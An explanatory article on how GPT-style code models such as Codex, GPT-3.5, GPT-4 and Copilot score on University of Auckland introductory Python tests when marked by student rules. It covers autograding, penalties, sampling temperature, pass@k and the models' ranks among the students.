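# How GPT-style code models score on introductory programming exams when marked like students

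## How a programming exam is marked and how a model can sit one

A code model is a GPT-style language model that writes program code from a description in ordinary language. Since 2021, researchers have given these models exams that students in introductory programming courses had already sat, marked the answers by the same rules, and placed the results among the students' scores. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, recounts the best-known case, in which OpenAI's Codex ranked 17th alongside 71 students at the University of Auckland. Such a rank depends on many small decisions about marking, most of which teachers made long before anyone considered giving the exam to a machine.

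### What the exam asks

A first programming course, known in research as CS1, teaches beginners to write short programs. Students learn to store a value under a name, repeat an action with a loop, choose between actions with a condition, and put code in a function that other code can call. Courses taught in Python also cover its basic containers: strings (pieces of text), lists, tuples (lists that the program cannot change) and dictionaries (values stored under keys, as a phone book lists numbers under names). The Auckland exams drew on all four. According to *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, the questions ranged from simple calculations, such as adding up a series of simulated dice rolls, to tasks such as finding which keys in a dictionary share the largest value and returning them as a sorted list.

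One Auckland question, `count_odd`, gives an idea of the scale. The student has to write a function that counts odd numbers. Take the input to be a list of whole numbers, and a complete answer fits in six lines:

```
def count_odd(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder after a division, so the condition in the fourth line is true exactly when `n` is odd. Anyone who has programmed for a year would write this without thinking, but a beginner in an invigilated exam (supervised, timed and without outside help) can get it wrong in several ways. The marking rules determine how many marks each mistake loses.

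### How software marks the answer

Courses with hundreds of students often mark with an autograder, software that runs the submitted code on prepared inputs and checks the outputs. The idea goes back to the 1960s. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 121 papers and found that most of the tools assess correctness, typically with unit tests, which are small checks that each compare what a function printed or returned with the expected value.

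Suppose a student indents the last line of `count_odd` too far, so that `return count` sits inside the loop. The function now stops after it has looked at the first number. Four tests might turn out like this:

| Input | Expected | Faulty function returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 4, 7] | 2 | 1 | fail |
| [2, 4] | 0 | 0 | pass |
| [5] | 1 | 1 | pass |
| [ ] (empty list) | 0 | nothing | fail |

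If the teacher gives partial credit in proportion to the tests passed, the student gets half the marks. Under all-or-nothing marking, where code must pass every test to earn any marks, the student gets none. That seems harsh for one misplaced line, but proportional marking would also give half marks to a function containing only `return 0`, which would be odd, because that function passes two of these four tests as well.

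An exam can soften the harsh rule by using CodeRunner, a free plug-in for the teaching platform Moodle. The University of Canterbury in New Zealand has used it for the final exams of its first-year Python course since 2014. According to Moodle's *CodeRunner question type*, students press a button, see at once how their code did on the tests, and can correct it and resubmit, typically for a small penalty. The penalty is the share of a question's marks that a student loses for each incorrect submission before a correct one. Marking is usually all-or-nothing, but a teacher can choose to give marks by the number of tests passed. So the student with the misplaced `return` would probably spot the failure, move the line and lose a few percent of the marks.

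Messer and colleagues note in their review of autograders that students must often reproduce the tested output exactly and use the function names that the teacher chose. A program that prints the right sentence without its full stop can therefore fail. Teachers also tend to hide some or all of the tests when the mark counts, because a student who can see them all could write the expected values into the code. Few of the tools in the review assess whether the code is readable, well documented or easy to maintain, so a poorly written program that passes every test usually gets full marks, whether a student or a model wrote it.

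In other courses, people mark the answers. A human marker can give credit for a sound idea in code that does not run, but Messer and colleagues warn that accuracy and consistency are more likely to vary when several people mark.

### How a code model answers

A code model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the question and what it has generated so far. The software running the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One complete answer is called a draw. Since each pick affects all the later ones, two draws from the same prompt (the text that the model receives) can soon differ. For example, one draw for `count_odd` may contain the loop above while another uses a single line, and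 one of them may be right and the other wrong.

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the likelier token's probability rises to about 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at 2. Teaching material from the University of New Mexico describes these effects as sharpening and flattening the distribution. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* has a model complete a sentence about the sky on a sunny day at a temperature of 2. "Blue" is still a common completion, but the sky may also be "listening to old radio static".

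Commercially served models still vary their answers at temperature 0, even though the software always takes the most likely token at that setting and should give identical answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found the same for program code, and listed arithmetic rounding and the behaviour of graphics processors among the suspected causes. Lower temperatures made the answers more alike, but the share of tests passed stayed about the same.

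An examiner in 2026 may not be able to set the temperature. GPT-5 did not let users set it, and developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 must leave the setting out, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The examiner can still repeat the exam and see how much the results vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. Writing test cases is a different task from sitting an exam, but the result shows that a total can vary less than the answers that go into it.

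How much luck there is in a single draw depends on the question. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, gives the chance that one draw from the model passes all the tests for three sample problems. The chance was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions (a task similar to `count_odd`), and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a text. On an exam made up of these three questions, with one draw for each, Codex would usually solve exactly one. But it would solve none in about one sitting in twelve, and two or more in about one in six.

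Resubmission also works differently for a model. A student who resubmits has normally seen a failed test and changed something. A model given the same prompt again doesn't know what failed, and at a low temperature it may well repeat the mistake. Chen and colleagues found that for one of the smaller versions of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 when only one attempt counted and 0.8 when the model had a hundred attempts and needed one success. At the higher temperature, each attempt is a bit worse, but the attempts vary more and fail in different places.

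### From answers to a rank

The comparison with students takes four steps:

1. The researchers give the model the questions as the students saw them. In the Auckland case they entered the text of each question word for word.
2. They run the model's code on the tests that the students' code had to pass or, where people mark the exam, have the answers marked by the same scheme.
3. They apply the same question weights and penalties, a question weight being the number of marks that a question is worth.
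4. They place the model's total among the students' totals.

The third step is a sum over all the questions in the exam:

total = sum of (question weight × fraction earned)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1. With partial credit, it can be the share of tests passed. Under all-or-nothing marking with penalties, it is 0 if the model never solves the question. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the penalties incurred before the model solved it.

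Suppose an exam has four questions worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 marks, with all-or-nothing marking and a penalty of 10% of a question's marks for each incorrect submission. A model solves the first and third questions with one submission each, needs three for the second, and never solves the fourth. Its total is 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 1 + 8 × 0 = 11.2 out of 20.

Now suppose that five students sat this exam and scored 19, 15, 12, 10 and 7. They are the comparison group, the students the researchers compare the model with. Rank is a score's place in the list from highest to lowest. Three students scored higher than the model's 11.2, so it ranks fourth. Percentile is the percentage of the comparison group that scored lower. Two of the five students did, so the model is at the 40th percentile. Rank is a rather coarse measure in so small a group, since any score between 10 and 12 would also have ranked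 fourth.

It is easy to make the comparison unfair at the third step by giving the model partial credit that the students did not get. Suppose the model's code for the fourth question passed six of its ten tests. Partial credit would add 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 marks, for a total of 16, and the model would move up to second place and the 80th percentile with the same code. Some of the students presumably had half-working answers to that question as well, and got no marks for them. Partial credit is a fair rule if the students' papers are re-marked the same way.

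### What a benchmark leaves out

Developers usually measure code models with a benchmark rather than an exam. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that anyone can run on any model. Chen and colleagues released one of the most widely used, HumanEval, together with Codex. It consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, each with the first line of a function, a short description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 unit tests. A generated program has to pass all the tests for its problem, so the marking is all-or-nothing, as in many exams. But every problem counts the same, and the score is the share solved.

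There is also no penalty for failed attempts. The usual measure, pass@k, treats a problem as solved if at least one of k draws passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 draws per problem, counted the number c that passed, and worked out the chance that k draws picked at random from the 200 would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems

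Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a single draw, the formula reduces to c/n. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one draw each and 70.2% with a hundred draws each. In an exam that deducts marks for wrong submissions, a student who submitted 99 wrong programs before the right one would earn no marks.

HumanEval comes with no student scores, so the 28.8% can be compared only with other models' results. On the same problems, GPT-J, an openly available language model, solved 11.4% and GPT-3 solved none. Chen and colleagues compare some of the problems to simple questions from software job interviews, which gives a rough idea of the difficulty. HumanEval is also no longer useful for telling the best models apart. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) put the leading models at or above 95% and attribute most of the remaining errors to faults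 in the problem set.

An exam provides the missing comparison with people, because a model's total of 15 out of 20 can be set beside the totals of students who answered the same questions under the same rules. The teachers of that course know which grade a 15 earns, how many of the class usually reach it, and what a student with that mark can normally do, though this last point may not hold for a model with the same mark. But the scale is specific to the course. HumanEval is the same 164 problems in every laboratory, whereas 15 out of 20 may be an ordinary mark in one course and the best of the year in another with a harder paper or a weaker class.

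## Codex on two Python tests at the University of Auckland

In September 2021, several weeks after OpenAI opened Codex to outside programmers, a group of computing teachers gave it 23 questions that students in Auckland's introductory course had answered the year before. Finnie-Ansley, Denny and colleagues (2022) published the results in *The Robots Are Coming*. The paper was the first in a computing education venue to assess how well language models write code, according to *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, a later article by several of the same people.

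The Next Web (2021) quoted OpenAI's researchers as expecting "a strong student who completes an introductory computer science course" to solve a larger share of problems than the 12-billion-parameter Codex. The Auckland teachers could check this against student marks, which OpenAI's researchers did not have. The teachers also worried that a student who could not program at all might pass by giving the questions to such a tool. This explains some of their choices, in particular their willingness to add a full stop that Codex had left out.

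### The tests and the students

Both tests took place under invigilation in 2020. The first had 11 questions and the second had 12.

| Question weight | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mark | Q1, Q11 | Q11, Q12 |
| 2 marks | Q2 to Q10 | Q1 to Q3, Q5 to Q8 |
| 3 marks | none | Q4, Q9, Q10 |
| Total | 20 | 25 |

Marking was all-or-nothing, with a penalty of 5% of the question's marks for each wrong submission, up to a limit of 50%. A student who solved a question after k wrong submissions therefore earned

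mark = weight × (1 − 0.05k), for k up to 10

and a student who never solved it earned nothing. A two-mark question solved on the fourth submission was worth 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 marks. After ten wrong submissions the penalty stopped growing, so as far as the formula went, a student could keep trying for the remaining half of the marks until time ran out.

Finnie-Ansley and colleagues do not name the class, but it was probably the Summer School class of January and February 2020. Its outline, the University of Auckland's *COMPSCI 101* (2020), lists two invigilated computer-based tests worth 20% and 25% of the final grade, with every question answered in CodeRunner, the marking software described earlier. The second-semester class is a less likely match because, according to the University of Auckland's *Tests and Exams* (2020), those students took their first test at home or wherever else they were.

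If the students were in the summer class, they had their first lab on 9 or 10 January and had been writing Python for about two weeks at the first test, on 22 January, and four weeks at the second, on 7 February. The timetable was compressed, and each lab was followed by a short timed CodeRunner exercise for practice. Codex would therefore be compared with students who had had a month of intensive teaching, rather than a full semester.

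The second-semester page also lists the conditions for that class's supervised test, and the summer tests may well have had similar ones. Students had two and a half hours and could use one sheet of handwritten notes and the standard Python documentation, but had no internet access. They could also run their code in IDLE, the simple editor that comes with Python, before pasting it into CodeRunner, so they could find and fix crashes without losing marks to penalties.

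### How Codex took the tests

The Codex model tested was the first version of code-davinci-001, according to *The Robots are Here* (2023), a report by an international working group that later repeated the experiment. Codex was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of code from more than 50 million public repositories. A user gave it the beginning of a file, and it generated a continuation.

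The researchers put the text of each question between triple quotation marks, which Python programmers use for descriptions inside a program. To the model, the question therefore looked like the opening of a Python file, and the likeliest thing to follow was code that did what the description said. They set the temperature to 0.9 and allowed at most ten draws per question. Each draw went through the same tests as the students' code, with three possible outcomes:

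- If the code passed every test, the question was solved and the researchers moved on.
- If the output was wrong only in some trivial detail of formatting, such as a missing comma, they corrected the code by hand and counted the correction as an extra submission.
- If the code failed in any other way, they gave Codex the same prompt again.

Suppose Codex's first answer to a two-mark question is wrong, and its second is right except for a missing full stop. The researchers add the full stop, and the third submission passes. Codex has made two wrong submissions, so it gets 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 marks.

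After an incorrect submission, CodeRunner showed students the first test their code had failed, and they could debug. Codex got just the same prompt again, and its next answer was likely to differ only because the temperature was high.

The hand corrections were an exception, because a person used the failed test to improve the next submission. The rule still seems fair, since a student who had left out a full stop would have seen the mismatch, added the full stop and lost the same 5%. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* justifies the corrections on the grounds that a student copying from Codex would have made them too. But the score therefore reflects Codex's work with a little human help. Without that help, a model that left out the full stop in all ten draws would have lost all the marks for the question.

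The time limit favoured Codex, which lost only 5% for a wrong submission. A student in a two-and-a-half-hour test also loses the minutes spent finding the mistake, and that lost time usually matters more than the 5%.

### Where the marks went

Codex scored 15.7 out of 20 on the first test and 19.5 out of 25 on the second, or 78.5% and 78.0%. It solved 19 of the 23 questions within ten draws. The four that it did not solve cost it 3 marks on each test, and the rest of the loss must come from penalties:

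| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks available | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Lost on unsolved questions | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Lost to penalties | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Codex's score | 15.7 | 19.5 | 35.2 |

According to Moodle, CodeRunner's typical marking is meant to base a student's total mainly on which questions they solve, and secondarily on how many submissions each one takes.

Codex lost 3.8 marks to penalties for wrong submissions, which means it made at least 30 of them on questions that it eventually solved, including those that failed only on formatting. On the first test, each wrong submission deducted at most 0.1 marks (5% of a two-mark question), so a loss of 1.3 marks means at least 13 wrong submissions. On the second test, where three questions were worth 3 marks, the maximum penalty was 0.15 marks, so a loss of 2.5 means at least 17.

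Most of these wrong submissions came from fewer than half of the solved questions. If formatting slips are forgiven, Codex solved ten of the 23 questions (43.5%) on the first draw, a figure that *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) cites from the paper. It solved another nine only on a later draw. Even if all ten of the first-draw answers had needed a correction, the other nine questions would account for at least 20 wrong submissions, an average of more than two each.

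The nine questions that needed retries made a large difference to the score. The ten that Codex solved on its first attempt were worth between 18 and 23 marks, depending on which they were, so with one attempt per question it would have earned between 40% and 51% of the marks. Students in the summer class needed at least 50% on the two tests combined to pass the course, so Codex was borderline at best on its first attempts but did well with retries.

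The question weights also raised Codex's score slightly. Codex failed four questions, 17% of the total, but they carried only 13% of the marks because two of them, the last question on each test, were worth one mark each. Teachers often end a test with a hard question worth few marks, to challenge the best students without costing the others much of their grade.

### The four unsolved questions

On the first test, Codex failed the last two questions, Q10 and Q11. Q10 asked for a program that prints every word in a sentence that starts with a given letter. The question stated that the sentence would end with a full stop, and the tests expected the last word without it. This is easy in Python if one can use `split()`, a built-in command that cuts a text into words. But *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* mentions `split()` as an example of a feature that some questions disallowed,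 and Q10 is very likely the question it has in mind. Without `split()`, the program has to build up each word one character at a time:

```
def print_words(sentence, letter):
    word = ""
    for ch in sentence:
        if ch == " " or ch == ".":
            if word != "" and word[0] == letter:
                print(word)
            word = ""
        else:
            word = word + ch
```

For the sentence "Sam saw seven swans." and the letter "s", this prints "saw", "seven" and "swans". It skips "Sam" because Python treats "S" and "s" as different letters. A teacher bans `split()` because it separates the words automatically, and the student is supposed to show how to do that.

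Codex often used the banned features anyway, presumably because of its training data. Programmers routinely use `split()` to get the words of a sentence, and almost nobody outside a classroom has to avoid it. That makes `split()` a very likely continuation of a description of the task, and one sentence forbidding it may not be enough to change that. Retries don't help much with this kind of fault. Ten draws will almost certainly include a correct answer if the model gets the question right half the time, but will include one only about 5% of the time if it gets it right once in 200 draws.

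Q11, worth one mark, was more of a puzzle. The program had to sort four numbers using only `min()` and `max()`, which return the smallest and largest of the values given to them, without lists, loops or conditions. One solution splits the numbers into two pairs and finds the smaller and larger number in each. The smaller of the two small numbers is the smallest of all, and the larger of the two large numbers is the largest. Comparing the remaining two puts them in order. This program is only a few lines long, but common programs don't sort numbers this way because Python has a command that sorts a list of any length.

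On the second test, Codex had trouble drawing with text. Q12 asked for a bar graph made of characters, based on the values in a dictionary. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* reports that Codex did poorly on text patterns such as geometric shapes, especially when students had to infer the rule from examples. Q12 was worth one mark and Codex lost three on this test, so the other unsolved question must have been worth two. It was probably another drawing task.

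To see why such questions are awkward, suppose that a question gives only this output for the input 3:

```
  *
 ***
*****
```

A student can see a triangle and guess that the input is its height. For an input of 4, the bottom row should have seven stars, and the top row three spaces before its single star. But the picture does not show whether spaces also follow the stars, and an autograder that compares output character by character may reject an answer that gets this wrong. A student who guesses wrong sees the expected output beside their own and can correct the spacing for a 5% penalty. Codex had to get it right from the examples alone. It also had to work out a two-dimensional shape from text received as a single sequence of tokens, in which characters that line up on the screen may be far apart.

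Codex solved many questions that needed loops, conditions or dictionaries, so neither kind of failure is strong evidence about whether it could handle them. On the first test it failed questions where the teachers had ruled out the usual method, and on the second it failed questions whose text did not fully describe the task. Teachers write such questions to see whether students understand what a built-in command does or can work out a rule from a few cases. The questions were hard for Codex only by accident, and most of that difficulty did not last. *The Robots are Here* reports that when GPT-4 was given the questions in 2023, it failed only the one about the bar graph.

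### Seventeenth place

The researchers averaged each student's percentages on the two tests and did the same for Codex, which averaged 78.25%. Codex ranked 17th when placed among the 71 students who had completed both tests. Assuming no ties, 55 of those students scored lower, so Codex was at about the 77th percentile.

*Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* describes this as the top quartile, which is only just correct. There were 72 scores including Codex's, so the top quarter ended at 18th place, and Codex would have fallen outside it if two more students had scored higher. Counting only students who completed both tests also matters a little, because it excludes anyone who dropped the course after a bad first test, and most of those students would have ranked below Codex.

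OpenAI's researchers had predicted that a strong student would do better than Codex, and this was correct if "strong student" means somebody in roughly the top fifth of the class. Sixteen students beat the model, and the other 55 lost to it. A reader of the prediction in the summer of 2021 might not have expected so many to lose, especially as the paper that introduced Codex had reported that it solved only 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one draw each. Part of the gap between that figure and Codex's 78% total on the Auckland questions comes from the number of draws. Codex solved 43.5% of the Auckland questions on the first draw, with formatting slips forgiven, and further draws raised the total to 78%.

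Codex seems unlikely to have seen the two tests before. The University of Auckland published old papers with model answers on the course page, but in late 2020 the most recent mid-semester test listed there was from 2019, when the course still had a single test on paper. Codex may have learned from similar questions in those old papers and in many public repositories. Students may have learned from the old papers too, since the page recommended them as practice. Prior exposure is a more serious concern for models trained after 2023, because the working group put the questions and their tests online.

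The two tests made up 45% of the grade in the summer class. A handwritten final exam made up another 25%, and the rest came from labs, assignments and the short timed exercises. In the labs, tutors checked the style of the code as well as its output. Finnie-Ansley and colleagues tested Codex on the part of the course that suited it best, which was writing short programs from short descriptions and being marked only on the output.

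### The Rainfall problem

In the same paper's second experiment, Codex did much worse than students on the Rainfall problem, a standard exercise in research on how people learn to program. The task is to average a series of rainfall readings while handling invalid ones, such as negative values. Seppälä, Ihantola and colleagues noted in *Do We Know How Difficult the Rainfall Problem is?* (2015) that the problem has a reputation for being surprisingly difficult for students in a first programming course, although it sounds easier than sorting four numbers without a list.

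A typical attempt looks like this:

```
def average_rainfall(readings):
    total = 0
    days = 0
    for amount in readings:
        if amount >= 0:
            total = total + amount
            days = days + 1
    return total / days
```

For the readings 4, −1 and 6, the function ignores −1 and returns 10 / 2 = 5. But if the list is empty or contains only negative readings, `days` is still zero at the end, so the last line divides by zero and the program crashes. Two more lines would prevent this, but the programmer has to think of the case first, and some versions of the problem don't say what the answer should be when there is nothing to average.

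Researchers have worded the problem in many ways, and the details change the correct answer. In one wording, a day with negative rainfall counts as a day with no rain. The readings above then average 10 / 3, or about 3.3, and the function is wrong, although its logic would be correct for another wording.

Finnie-Ansley and colleagues took seven wordings, six named after the researchers who had used them and one about apples. They gave each to Codex 50 times and ran all 350 answers on ten tests. They mainly wanted to see how much the answers varied, which matters for catching copied code with software that looks for similar programs. The answers varied a good deal in length and structure, although Codex mostly used the expected kind of loop for each wording.

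Across the seven wordings of the problem, Codex passed close to 50% of the test cases on average, and it did poorly when the input contained no valid values. On the wording about apples, 45 students averaged 84% and Codex averaged 54%, even though the problem was fairly simple and Codex had beaten most of the class on the two Python tests.

The main reason is that the two experiments scored Codex differently. On the tests, its mark for a question depended on whether any of its first ten draws was right. On Rainfall, its score was the average of all 50 draws, so a right answer couldn't make up for a wrong one. Students could retry in both experiments, and many of them had probably corrected code after seeing it fail to reach their 84%, whereas Codex's 54% is an average of 50 first drafts.

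Retrying is especially helpful on this problem. A student whose program crashes on an empty list learns from the failed test that the program must handle empty lists, and often what it should return for them. The student can then fix it quickly. Codex had only the problem's wording, and any programmer would have had to guess at what the wording left out.

The scoring differed too. Rainfall gave credit for each test case passed, whereas the Python tests gave marks only for passing every case, so one result cannot be converted into the other. If 54% of Codex's answers to the apples wording had passed all ten cases and the others none, Codex would have earned about 96% of the question's marks on average under the exam rules, with up to ten draws and 5% off for each failure. If every answer had instead passed five or six cases, because all of them crashed on the same awkward inputs, the Rainfall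 average could still have been 54%, but Codex would have earned nothing under the exam rules.

It would be fairer to compare Codex's single draws with the students' first submissions, before they had seen a failed test, or to show Codex the failed test after each draw, as CodeRunner did for the students. Finnie-Ansley and colleagues did neither, so the 30-point gap is poor evidence that the students were better at the problem itself.

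## Later models on the same questions, and Codex on the second course

In July 2023, an international working group gave the Auckland questions to three newer models. GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time, powered the paid version of ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 powered the free version. The third was GitHub Copilot, a plug-in that suggests code as a programmer types. It originally ran on Codex and was free for students. The group's report, *The Robots are Here*, lists how many attempts each model needed for each question, so readers can work out the marks question by question.

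Finnie-Ansley and colleagues supplied the questions and tests. The working group followed their exam procedure, including the ten draws and the hand corrections, and used the same temperature for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Copilot completes a file instead of answering a prompt, so the group pasted each question into an empty file and accepted the first suggestion. When Copilot suggested nothing, which was rare, they typed `def`, the word that begins a Python function, and it continued. Its answers to the same question varied less than the other two models' answers did, possibly because it ran at a lower temperature, so generating a second or third answer is less useful. Sometimes it wrote only the first line of a function and a comment with an instruction for the user to write the code there.

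### From attempts to marks

In the table below, a dash means that none of the ten draws passed, and "2*" means that the first draw was right except for a formatting slip. GPT-3.5, for example, would print "The sum is" and the number but leave out the full stop that the tests expected. The attempts come from the working group, and the marks are calculated from them using the Auckland question weights and the 5% penalty.

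| Test 1 | Weight | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 2*: 0.95 | 1: 1 | 2*: 0.95 |
| Q2 | 2 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 |
| Q3 | 2 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 |
| Q4 | 2 | 2*: 1.9 | 2*: 1.9 | 2*: 1.9 |
| Q5 | 2 | 1: 2 | 2*: 1.9 | 1: 2 |
| Q6 | 2 | 1: 2 | 2*: 1.9 | 1: 2 |
| Q7 | 2 | 2*: 1.9 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 |
| Q8 | 2 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 |
| Q9 | 2 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 |
| Q10 | 2 | 1: 2 | 1: 2 | –: 0 |
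| Q11 | 1 | 3: 0.9 | 1: 1 | –: 0 |
| Total | 20 | 19.65 | 19.7 | 16.85 |

Codex had also failed to solve Q10 and Q11. On Q11, the sorting puzzle, all ten of Copilot's programs followed the restrictions but had faulty logic. GPT-3.5 solved it with its first sample and GPT-4 with its third.

Copilot failed Q10, the question about words that start with a given letter, because its code left the closing full stop attached to the last word of the sentence. The working group had treated a missing full stop elsewhere as a slip and deducted 5%, but it treated this extra one as a real error, and Copilot lost both marks. The distinction is defensible, since adding a full stop to a fixed message takes one keystroke, whereas removing one from a word takes another step in the program. If the group had treated the error in Copilot's first draw as a slip and corrected it, Copilot would have earned 1.9 marks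 for the question and 18.75 on the test, which is 94% instead of 84%.

On the second test, all three models solved Q3, Q6, Q7, Q9 and Q10 on the first draw, for 12 marks. The other seven questions account for all the marks that they lost:

| Test 2 | Weight | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 2 | 1: 2 | 2*: 1.9 | 1: 2 |
| Q2 | 2 | 1: 2 | 2*: 1.9 | 1: 2 |
| Q4 | 3 | 1: 3 | 2: 2.85 | 1: 3 |
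| Q5 | 2 | 1: 2 | 2: 1.9 | 4*: 1.7 |
| Q8 | 2 | 2*: 1.9 | 2: 1.9 | 4: 1.7 |
| Q11 | 1 | 2: 0.95 | 1: 1 | 1: 1 |
| Q12 | 1 | –: 0 | –: 0 | –: 0 |
| Total with the other five | 25 | 23.85 | 23.45 | 23.4 |

Adding the two tests together shows what had changed since Codex:

| Both tests | Codex | Copilot | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved (of 23) | 19 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Solved on first draw, slips forgiven | 10 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
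| Marks lost on unsolved questions | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Marks lost to penalties | 3.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Total (of 45) | 35.2 | 40.25 | 43.15 | 43.5 |

Copilot solved one more question than Codex but scored about five marks more, three of them from making fewer wrong submissions. Codex needed retries for nine of the questions it solved, compared with two each for Copilot and GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. The newer models therefore depended much less on the generous rule of ten draws. A student copying from one of them in 2023 would usually have got a program on the first try that worked or was wrong only by a full stop.

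### What the models still got wrong

All three models failed Q12 on the second test, which involved drawing a bar graph in text. Many of Copilot's suggestions were cut off and would not run. Many of its other suggestions drew the same graph whatever dictionary the function received.

If the bars stand upright, the values 3, 1 and 2 might give this graph:

```
*
*   *
* * *
```

Python prints from the top row down, so a program that draws upright bars has to find the largest value, start at that height, and decide for every bar in each row whether to print a star or a space. For horizontal bars, it only has to print one row of stars per value. GPT-4 is unlikely to have failed that ten times, so the question probably required upright bars or some other awkward layout. The question was worth one mark, so a model could fail it completely and still score 24 out of 25.

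The working group also repeated the Rainfall experiment, but it used the exam procedure of up to ten draws for each wording instead of generating 50 separate answers. The results therefore can't be compared directly with Codex's average of 54% on the wording about apples. All three newer models solved that wording on the first draw, and GPT-4 also solved the other six wordings, each after one formatting correction.

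GPT-3.5 failed the wording in which a day with negative rainfall counts as a day with no rain. All ten of its programs left such days out of the average, although the question stated the rule. Copilot made the same mistake, and it failed two more wordings because none of its programs handled an empty list. It solved another on its tenth and last attempt.

### The published score for GPT-4

*Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* gives GPT-4 99.5% on the first test and 94.4% on the second, and reports that only three of the 71 students outscored it overall. These percentages do not match the attempt counts. A score of 99.5% is 19.9 out of 20, which is correct only if formatting slips are not penalized and GPT-4 loses only 0.1 marks, for its two wrong answers on Q11. The working group's method counts each slip as an attempt, which gives 19.65, or 98.25%.

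The published score on the second test is 94.4%, or 23.6 out of 25. The score calculated from the attempt counts is 23.85 (95.4%) if slips are penalized and 23.95 (95.8%) if they are not, so neither matches the published score.

The mismatch makes little difference to GPT-4's rank. Its average over the two tests is 96.95% by the published figures and 96.8% when calculated from the attempt counts with slips penalized. Its rank would change only if a student's average fell between those figures. Three students scored higher and none tied with it, so GPT-4 ranks fourth, at about the 96th percentile. Sixteen students scored higher than Codex, so 13 scored between the two models.

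The other two models, GPT-3.5 and Copilot, averaged 96.2% and 88.9% but have no published rank. Both averages fall between Codex's and GPT-4's, so both models would rank somewhere from 4th to 17th, with GPT-3.5 presumably near the top of that range.

### Scores close to full marks

On the first test GPT-3.5 scored 19.7 and GPT-4 scored 19.65, although GPT-4 was generally the better model. Both solved every question. GPT-4 lost slightly fewer marks to formatting slips, 0.25 against 0.3, but it also lost 0.1 for two wrong attempts at the sorting puzzle. Without the formatting deductions, GPT-3.5 would still have led, by 20 to 19.9. The 0.05-mark gap is half the deduction for a single slip on a two-mark question, and each model took the test only once, at a high temperature, so a second run could easily have reversed the order.

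This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when many scores are so close to full marks that an exam can barely separate the candidates. Over both tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 failed the same single question, so only penalties separated their scores. The difference was 0.35 marks out of 45, or less than one percentage point.

The gap between the two models was wider on harder problems. The working group also gave each model one attempt at each of 4,946 problems from APPS, a collection taken from programming websites and contests. GPT-4's code passed every test on 36.1% of the problems and GPT-3.5's on 21.0%. These percentages may be too high, because solutions to many of the problems are public and both models may have seen some of them in training. That would not explain why the models were 15 points apart here but almost level on the Auckland tests.

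GPT-4 also outscored GPT-3.5 on FalconCode, a collection of introductory exercises from the United States Air Force Academy. On the 236 exercises with complete instructions and valid tests, GPT-4 averaged 74.1% and GPT-3.5 51.4%, a bigger gap than on APPS. Many of GPT-4's failures were programs with the wrong structure, such as a function that returned a value when the tests expected a program that asked for input and printed the result. Forgiving these, along with a few programs that used an unexpected library, would have raised GPT-4's average to 86.8%. Some of the gap between the models may therefore come from how well each inferred the expected format rather than from programming ability.

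The ceiling also limits what we can learn from GPT-4's rank among the students. The model averaged 96.95%, so the three students who beat it were at most about three points ahead. The bar graph was worth two points of that average. Those students may have been far better programmers than GPT-4, or they may have been good at drawing with text and careful about full stops. The two tests had no harder questions that could distinguish these possibilities.

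### Codex on the second course

One way to avoid the ceiling is to use exams from a later course. In *My AI Wants to Know If This Will Be on the Exam*, published in 2023, Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave Codex exam questions from CS2, the course after CS1. CS2 often covers data structures, which organise data so that programs can use it efficiently. In a binary search tree, for example, each value has smaller values below it on the left and larger ones on the right. A program looking for 7 in a tree with 10 at the top can go left and ignore everything on the right. Students have to write the code that builds and searches the tree, which takes more planning than a loop over a list.

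Codex again placed in the top 25% of students, according to *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*. Petrovska, Clift and colleagues (2024) report that it solved most of the Python exercises, and University College Dublin's *Generative AI in Computing Education* describes it as doing almost as well as on the first course. One could conclude that Codex could handle data structures about as well as it handled loops and dictionaries.

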